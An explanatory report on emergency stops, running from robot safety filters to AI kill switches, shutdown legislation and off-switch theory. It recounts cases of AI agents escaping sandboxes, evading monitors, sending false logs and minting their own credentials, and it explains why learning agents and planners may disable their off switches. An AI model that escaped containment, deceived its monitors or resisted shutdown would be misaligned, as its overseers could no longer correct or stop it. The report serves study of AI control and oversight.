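American F-16 fighters have had such a system since 2014, although their main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, which proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false intervention would probably make pilots switch it off. The system normally waits until it has less than 1.5 seconds left to act.

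The backup usually has to be simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system runs. This allows more capable backups, but the checks still have to be right. In one case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of simulated F-16s, and the checks prevented every collision.

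### Where the safety channel is blind

The vehicle's monitor decides correctly only if its distance measurement is correct. If the wall is glass and the laser scanner measures to a shelf two metres behind it, the monitor will let the vehicle drive into the glass. Similarly, a faulty navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not act if a part it depends on has failed. Leaving the pilot in control is reasonable when the pilot is probably awake, but a robot whose main controller nobody trusts should stop if its monitor has such a failure.

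The channel also covers only the dangers its designers defined. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, notes that developers must express each harm as a checkable requirement before any filter can prevent it. A distance limit can stop a kitchen robot from hitting someone, but not from mixing two cleaning agents that react with each other. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most such systems for cars deal with collisions and road boundaries, so they could approve every turn on a route that ends in a restricted area.

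### Filters on robots run by large models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" into movements. They can attempt many tasks that nobody programmed, but have no built-in guarantee against hitting things. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to add that guarantee with safety filters, which change the model's commands as little as possible.

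Most of these filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 2 per second. At 50 cm the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s, at 10 cm at up to 0.2 m/s, and at the edge not at all. The arm slows down smoothly and can often slide past the obstacle without stopping.

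*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter around the single most threatening obstacle, which a separate model picks out. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds moving obstacles. All three papers test simulated arms run by the same model, π0.5, on cluttered versions of household tasks.

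| Test | Filter | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | 17% | 58% | Not given |
| | Their own | 69% | 68% | Not given |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 23% | 49% | 18% |
| | Hu and colleagues' | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| | Their own | 91% | 56% | 52% |
| Park, Zhang and colleagues, moving obstacles | None | 24% | 69% | 21% |
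| | Locates obstacles once, at the start | 29% | 64% | 26% |
| | Locates obstacles at every step | 73% | 69% | 56% |

The filters prevent most collisions and often help the robot finish its task, because a robot that knocks over a carton may block its own path. A filter that locates obstacles only once is almost useless if they move.

Even in the best result, the arm hit something in about 1 episode in 11. By the earlier calculation, a single-channel stop circuit fails about once in 230 demands. The comparison is rough, because the researchers placed these obstacles where the arm was likely to hit them, and none was a person. But it shows that the filters are far less reliable than a factory safety function is expected to be.

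Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the filter has located the obstacle accurately and completely. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as picking the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee also depends on what the sensors detect. A filter can also push the robot into positions that weren't in the model's training data. On one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39%, partly because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

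The software must also be fast. Wilkinson and colleagues' system took 260 milliseconds to map the whole workspace in 1 cm detail, and a person walks about 40 cm in that time. The researchers cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by using the fine detail only near the task. In a trial, a real robot arm completed two tasks while avoiding a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way. This is encouraging, but two completed tasks give little evidence about rare failures.

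A harder problem is that the filter must ignore the object the robot is picking up, because the robot has to touch it. Park, Zhang and colleagues identify that object from the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image the model is using. If the weights are unclear, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, and if no safe movement exists, the robot makes an emergency stop. But this method makes the filter depend on the model it is meant to check. If the model mistook a hand for a cup, the filter could ignore the hand. Wilkinson and colleagues identify the object with a separate image-recognition network, which is more independent but could make the same mistake.

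Some filters also learn what counts as dangerous. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that follow written constraints. They reduced collisions, but the robot still collided in 46 to 72% of episodes when the filters worked from images.

### Can a language model follow a stop rule?

A language model can also choose which skill a robot uses next. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave such models five explicit rules for a humanoid. One rule limited the robot to 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre, and another required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. Each session had 100 commands, including attempts to talk the model out of the rules. The tests used only text and simulated sensor readings.

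Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's average number of violations, from 3.8 to 7.2, although it reduced the other problems. These are small or older models, and current ones may well do better. But even zero violations in all ten of a model's sessions would show only that it breaks a rule in fewer than about 0.3% of turns.

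A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a half-metre limit every time, as long as the distance reading is right. Bajrami and colleagues want such code for hard limits, and language models for rules that are difficult to code, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. They also make the robot stop if its camera disconnects, but this doesn't help if the camera is working and a person goes undetected.

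### What the standards and the law require

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three cases:

- AI performs part of the safety function, such as a network that detects people.
- An ordinary safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as in Simplex.
- AI helps engineers design a safety function.

The last case can look harmless, because no AI runs on the finished machine. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), a language model helps to turn ISO 13849 into a formula for the minimum distance between robot and person, which ordinary software then enforces. The formula multiplies the highest relative speed by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the braking distance. For the 2 m/s arm from the earlier sections, with a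 delay of 0.1 s, that gives

3.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 m

But the person keeps walking while the arm brakes, so the arm needs about 1.7 m even with perfect sensors. The software would enforce the wrong distance every time, which makes this a systematic failure like those in the Therac-25.

TR 5469 only gives information. Its successor, TS 22440, is an unfinished technical specification in several parts, including guidance and examples of application. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification will cover the same three cases and how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the examples in April 2026.

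The EU's Machinery Regulation will set stricter rules for learned safety functions from 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers will have no transitional period in which to choose between it and the present directive. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess six categories, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists another category for machines with such systems built in, where only those systems need outside assessment.

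It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this reading, and the words could as easily mean a system that keeps changing in use. But the broad reading makes sense for safety, since a frozen network also lacks a written specification and can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

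Under either reading, a learned controller that performs no safety function falls outside these categories. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety channel.

### Should learned perception be able to trigger a stop?

The best argument for trusting a learned model with the stop is that simple sensors miss things. Most robots use laser scanners that scan a single horizontal plane, as Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* explains, so they can miss hanging cables, low obstacles or a person lying down. A neural network using camera images could recognise all three. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a network stopped a factory robot when it detected anything in the work area, and slowed the robot to 70% speed when something came near. The system intervened repeatedly as workers loaded materials, but the paper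 describes it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

The argument against trusting a learned network with the stop is that nobody can yet show how often it will fail. David Brandt, the technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, told Automation World that AI is entering robot safety slowly, partly because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. That difference is only part of the explanation, since engineers already accept random failures in relays. They can estimate how often a relay will fail, but have no comparable way to predict when a network will misread an image.

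Much of the disagreement disappears if the network can trigger a stop but not prevent one. Suppose a scanner detects 95 of 100 people who enter a robot's area and misses the five who lean in above its beam. A network detects 90% of people, whether or not the scanner detects them.

| What can stop the robot | People missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Network only | 10 |
| Scanner only | 5 |
| Either | 0.5 |

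The network is worse than the scanner, but it catches nine-tenths of what the scanner misses. If the network fails completely, the robot is as safe as it was with the scanner alone.

The drawback is false stops. If the network wrongly detects a person in 1 of every 100,000 images, a camera that takes 30 images a second will stop the robot about nine times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody will soon want to switch the network off. Requiring a detection in five images in a row would remove many of these stops but add more than a tenth of a second to the reaction time. It may be better to use the network to slow the robot first and the scanner to stop it.

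Networks can also help without triggering the stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), cameras record where people walk so that engineers can adjust the protective zones, while a laser scanner still stops the robot. The robot's speed follows a straight-line rule, chosen partly because a safety assessor can understand it.

The network becomes dangerous when a company uses it to justify removing another safeguard, such as the scanner or half a metre of separation, because its mistakes can then injure people. AECL made the same choice when it replaced interlocks with software.

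This division of labour works less well on public roads. A scanner can detect an object 100 m ahead, but a car that braked hard for every drifting plastic bag would cause crashes. The car has to tell a bag from a child, and no simple sensor can do that. Driverless cars therefore need learned perception in their safety decisions, and their makers have to show that it is good enough.

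## What would an emergency stop for an AI system consist of?

Cutting the power to a robot's motors stops it, even if a neural network controls it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computers, has no motors. Its model may run on thousands of chips in several data centres, while its actions take effect on other people's computers, so anyone who wants to stop it first has to choose what to stop.

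### From one request to a whole building

Suppose a company's AI agent pays invoices and starts sending money to the wrong accounts. The smallest stop would cancel the request it is working on. A larger one would end its session or revoke the passwords and access keys that let it into the bank's systems. The model's developer could block the company's account or take the model offline for every customer. Beyond that, someone could cut a network link, switch off chips or shut down a building.

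*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these intervention levels. Each level has one or more owners who have technical control over it and may not be the developer. Each allows narrow and broad actions. At the network level, an owner can block one address or disconnect many, but the broader action disrupts more people uninvolved in the problem. Blocking one account may be enough to stop a customer from misusing a model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad actions by different owners.

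*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the options in order, with the least precise and most costly last.

| Rung | Action | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
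| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the network | Network carriers, internet exchanges and shared data centres | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
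| 6 | Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

They illustrate the ladder with an imaginary case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and keeps creating new credentials for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The developer can't shut it down, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

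According to Feldgoise and colleagues, before people can order a shutdown, they need to know where the incident is coming from, what action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to check that it worked. The designer of a packing line answers these questions before the line first runs, and installs a red stop button on the wall. In the hacking case, people would have to answer them during the emergency.

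### Why cutting the power may not work

Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. One reason is that engineers design data centres to keep running. They include spare power supplies and servers so that a single failure can't cause a stop, whereas a stop circuit has two channels so that a single failure can't prevent one. Another reason, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), is that large models run in data centres around the world, and their developers may not control all of those data centres.

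When a data centre loses grid power, batteries typically carry the load until diesel generators start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and its generators produce 4 kWh from each litre of diesel. It burns

100,000/4 = 25,000 litres an hour

so a store of 1.2 million litres would last two days. A utility that disconnected the site would start that two-day clock, and the agent could keep working until the fuel ran out.

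The data centre's operator can shut down the backup supplies too, which makes rung 4 much more effective than rung 6 if the operator cooperates. If the operator doesn't cooperate, officials need legal authority. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US federal and state officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly and would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Their analysis covers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work at all if an agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

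Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more relaxed about the incidents seen so far. He told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. This is compatible with the view of Colgan and colleagues, because unplugging a cable works when the company wants to stop the model and controls the servers, and they consider cases where it doesn't control the servers or refuses to stop the model.

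### A signal that keeps chips running

Nitzberg suggests building a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips. The authorities would send a message every minute, and a chip that didn't receive it would stop working. This is the same principle as de-energise to trip, with a message in place of a current. The chip would stop even if it had backup power. It would also stop if officials didn't know which building it was in, so they wouldn't have to find an agent before stopping it.

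The price is spurious trips. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that all have to work together, and each chip misses one message in 10 million. A single chip would miss a message about once in 19 years, but the whole group would stop every

10,000,000/10,000 = 1,000 minutes

or about 17 hours. If the chips stopped only after missing ten messages in a row, random losses would hardly ever stop them, but a deliberate stop would take about ten minutes. Waiting for more messages doesn't help much against a long failure at the sender, a common cause that would stop every chip at once, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

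The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a slower version in 2024, in which chips would need a valid licence to operate, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If the authority decided to stop renewing licences, a chip would keep running until its current one expired. With 30-day licences, that would take 15 days on average.

Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An attacker who could forge the message could keep a chip running, and one who could block it could shut down a competitor's chips. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism into every advanced chip, and it would not affect chips already in use without it. Keep-alive signals therefore seem more useful as a long-term measure than in an emergency next year.

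### What AI companies can already stop

In July 2026, several models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, describes a new response procedure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

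OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In August, the monitoring covered training and tests that involved tools for the company's more capable models, and all tool use by Astra, its strongest model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November it covered every internal use involving tools.

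One strength of the 30-minute rule is that it makes being unsure a reason to stop, whereas a factory operator who is unsure whether a movement is dangerous tends to wait. However, the rule still depends on someone acting, so if nobody answers the page, the agent keeps running, just as a machine with normally open contacts does when the wire to its button breaks. OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is building automated shutdown, and its stated goal is a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

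On 20 September the company needed such a stop. An agent in a training sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan gives the times. The last column of the table assumes that the agent took one action every ten seconds.

| Time since the first successful query | What happened | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
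| 12 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert | 72 |
| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledged it | 90 |
| 42 minutes | The 30-minute limit would have expired | 252 |
| About 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff stopped the training run by hand | 972 |

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. The problem was detected and a person knew about it within 15 minutes, but about 90% of the agent's time online came after that. An agent's actions during the delay are like the distance a robot arm travels before it stops, and running a hundred agents at once multiplies those actions by a hundred. According to Axios, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That would have been valuable, but the September incident shows that an alert alone doesn't stop an agent.

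OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It planned to resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also decided never to resume training that model and to start a fresh run instead. This is stricter than the inspection ISO asks for before anyone resets an emergency stop.

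Anthropic has published more about detection than about shutdown. Its monitoring system can delay risky actions and alert people when it flags suspicious behaviour. Axios reports a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, that ran 40 simulated attacks past monitors ten times each. The monitors caught 8 attacks every time, caught 12 some of the time and missed 20 every time. If they had an independent 25% chance of catching an attack in each trial, they would have missed only about 2 of the 40 all ten times. The misses were therefore mostly systematic, and running the same monitors again would do little to catch them. An automatic stop that depended on these monitors would never have activated for 20 of the 40 attacks.

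MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, already sells a smaller stop, an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs, which works like a latch. MuleSoft claims the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the system knows about, but Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already obtained and used credentials unknown to their operators.

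### Who could order a shutdown?

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It was still in committee in mid-September.

It covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company must be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The government would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model,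 disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
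- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied, and the government would check that it had. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

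Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, could hardly afford to refuse, but one that takes in $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could pay the fine while it argued.

The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is both broader and narrower. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so it could meet the fourth definition without harming anyone. But the bill exempts incidents during structured testing. The summary presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, yet a company could argue that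 the exemption covered that incident because it began when a model escaped from a test.

The bill also fits the Brown paper's hacking case badly. The mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and an order to the developer would achieve nothing because the developer can't reach the adapted agent. Colgan and colleagues make the same general complaint about current proposals, that they settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

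A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September, according to Stan.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom separately signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance work on a kill switch for frontier models, the industry's most powerful, and to check regularly that it works. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four outside advisers, including specialists in AI governance. On 18 November, they recommended requiring companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*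 (2026).

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut them down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

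Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, The Next Web reports. This power resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop, and it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI says was the case in the Hugging Face break-in.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

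### The dispute over government kill switches

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill makes clear who would use it, but is weak on when its use would be justified. Every year, officials would have to update the bill's definitions of the companies and systems it covers, but they would not have to update its definition of an incident, which is the vaguest part. A government could use a loose definition to punish a company it disliked, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed.

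The sponsors reply that the government already shuts models down using laws meant for other purposes. In their summary, they cite the Commerce Department's use of an export law against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of the models' hacking abilities. This is a good argument for a dedicated shutdown power with limits and a way to challenge its use in court, but it is an equally good argument for defining clearly what triggers a shutdown.

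Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Rocket ranges dealt with the same conflict of interest by giving the destruct command to range staff, who don't bear the loss of the rocket. But a range officer watches the flight live, whereas a cabinet secretary would learn about most AI incidents from the company, which would have 15 days to report one under the federal bill. California's plan, in which the company acts first and the state steps in if it refuses, seems better, provided the state learns of the incident in time.

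Critics also worry about collateral harm. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that talk of a single switch is reductive because AI is part of a complex web of technologies. If hospitals, banks and software companies all use one model, a shutdown will interrupt them all. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network and supports the federal bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The comparison works for narrow stops, which would let companies take more risks with their agents. It works less well for shutting down a whole model, since braking one car doesn't stop every other car of the same make. The bill's graduated measures are a sensible response to this problem, if companies build them before an emergency.

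### How the proposals compare with a red button

The table compares three arrangements with the main requirements for emergency stops on machines.

| Requirement | OpenAI's pause procedure | AI Kill Switch Act | Keep-alive chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | No, staff investigate first | No, the secretary consults, then orders the company to act | Yes, the authority stops sending the message |
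| Always available | Only where monitoring runs and staff respond | Only after an incident, and only for large commercial providers | Only on chips with the mechanism |
| Overrides everything else | Not on 20 September, when the run continued | The order stands during an appeal, but the company has to carry it out | Yes, unless someone forges or bypasses the message |
| Latches until a deliberate reset | Yes in September, by company decision | No rule on restarting | Only if a returning message doesn't restart the chip |
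| Defined span of control | The flagged activity | Chosen for each order | Every chip that relies on the same signal |
| Known safe state | Reasonably clear for a training run | Officials must consider backup systems | None, since work simply ends |
| Tested | The automatic stop failed in real use | No explicit requirement for drills | Still a proposal |
| No need to weigh the effects | Nearly, because doubt means a pause | No, the order must be proportionate | No, because other users may lose service |

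The keep-alive chip works most like a red button, but it would be the hardest to use without thinking, because one decision could stop so much. OpenAI's rule comes closest to relieving people of that decision. It can do so because pausing a training run mostly wastes the company's time and money, much as stopping a press wastes a part.

Stopping an agent that is working for a customer is harder. If it has moved half of a hospital's patient records to a new system, ending its session may leave neither system usable. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would let the agent finish or undo its current step, then revoke its credentials and end the session. A separate timer would do both even if the agent had not finished. This assumes that the agent cooperates during the delay. Some effects also outlast any stop, such as messages the agent has sent, accounts it has opened and copies it has made.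 Someone has to find and remove them before the system is safe, as with the charge left in a motor drive's capacitors.

The lack of testing is the easiest gap to close. A company could plant a harmless violation in a training run without telling the staff on duty, and time how long the run takes to stop. A drill on the run that failed in September might have revealed the fault before an agent got online. California's proposed demonstrations would be a start, but a stop that works once in front of officials may not work at night a year later, after engineers have changed the software.

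## Which assumptions fail when the machine can learn and plan?

A shutdown drill on a training run is useful only if the agent behaves as it would in a real emergency. Machine builders can assume this, because a lathe does the same thing whether or not an inspector is watching. They also make four other assumptions that they rarely need to state.

| Assumption | How machine builders rely on it | What could break it |
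|---|---|---|
| The machine is indifferent to being stopped | They protect the button from dirt and accidental knocks, not from the machine | A stop lowers the score that the system is built to raise |
| Faults do not aim at the stop | They predict failures from averages for similar parts | Training or planning finds the rare case that the stop misses |
| Channels fail independently | They multiply the channels' failure probabilities | One strategy defeats both channels |
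| Past tests predict future behaviour | They count successful tests as evidence | The system behaves differently in tests |
| The machine cannot change its own safeguards | They expect only people to defeat a guard | An agent has permission to edit the software that monitors it |

A system can break the first assumption through trial and error or by planning ahead, even if it has no feelings or survival instinct.

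### Learning to avoid the button

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. On average, carrying boxes earns

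0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The designers chose the right rewards, but the interruptions changed the task.

Suppose the robot can also disable its off button before going out, and that the time this takes reduces its reward by 0.1. The table shows what the robot learns with and without the interruptions included in its estimates.

| Action | Learned value with interruptions | Learned value without interruptions |
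|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carry boxes | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| Disable the button, then carry boxes | **0.9** | 0.9 |

The two columns correspond to two learning algorithms. Sarsa estimates an action's value from what the robot actually did next, so every shutdown lowers the value of going outside. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken next. If an interruption only temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, it does not affect that estimate, and the robot has no reason to touch the button.

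Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. It then learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions:

- The reward function is correct for the task.
- The robot keeps trying every action in every situation, without limit.
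- The interruption does not always take effect at first. Its probability of working starts below 1 and rises towards 1, so that interruptions don't keep the robot from exploring.

These conditions are hard to meet outside a simulator. A robot that tries everything will eventually do something dangerous, such as driving off a loading dock, and a button that works only some of the time would not qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850. The result also describes long-run behaviour and sets no limit on how long the robot may take to reach it. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) note that such work had assumed perfect perception. When they added an adversary, they found a trade-off between learning the best behaviour and escaping dangers that the adversary creates.

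*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested several algorithms in a small simulated world where a supervisor might halt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward.

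The two algorithms that left the switch alone ignored anything that interfered with their later actions, including damage they had done to themselves. This was a weakness in another test, where the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Both algorithms learned to drink it. A real robot has to allow for its own worn brakes, so its designers would need to separate the interruptions it should ignore from the faults it should take into account.

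Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible gives little reason to think that today's AI agents are too.

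### A planner with a job to finish

A planner can predict interruptions without having experienced them. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a job worth 100 units, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch subtracts 1 unit.

Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Disable the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

In this calculation, the system needs to keep running only to finish its job, and almost any other job would create the same need.

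*The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose a solution in which the system's goal is to do what a person wants, but the system is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

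Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant program is considering an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The program thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she will agree, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth

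0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the bookings that Alice would have regretted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better when the system is unsure whether its action is good or bad. That uncertainty therefore gives the system a reason to keep its off switch.

### What happens as the system grows confident?

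The incentive weakens as the system becomes surer of what people want. If the program thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. A small chance of error can outweigh that difference. Suppose Alice's answer comes through wrongly with probability e, so that yes becomes no and no becomes yes. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

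which is less than 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%.

| Value the program expects | Book at once | Ask first, with no errors | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

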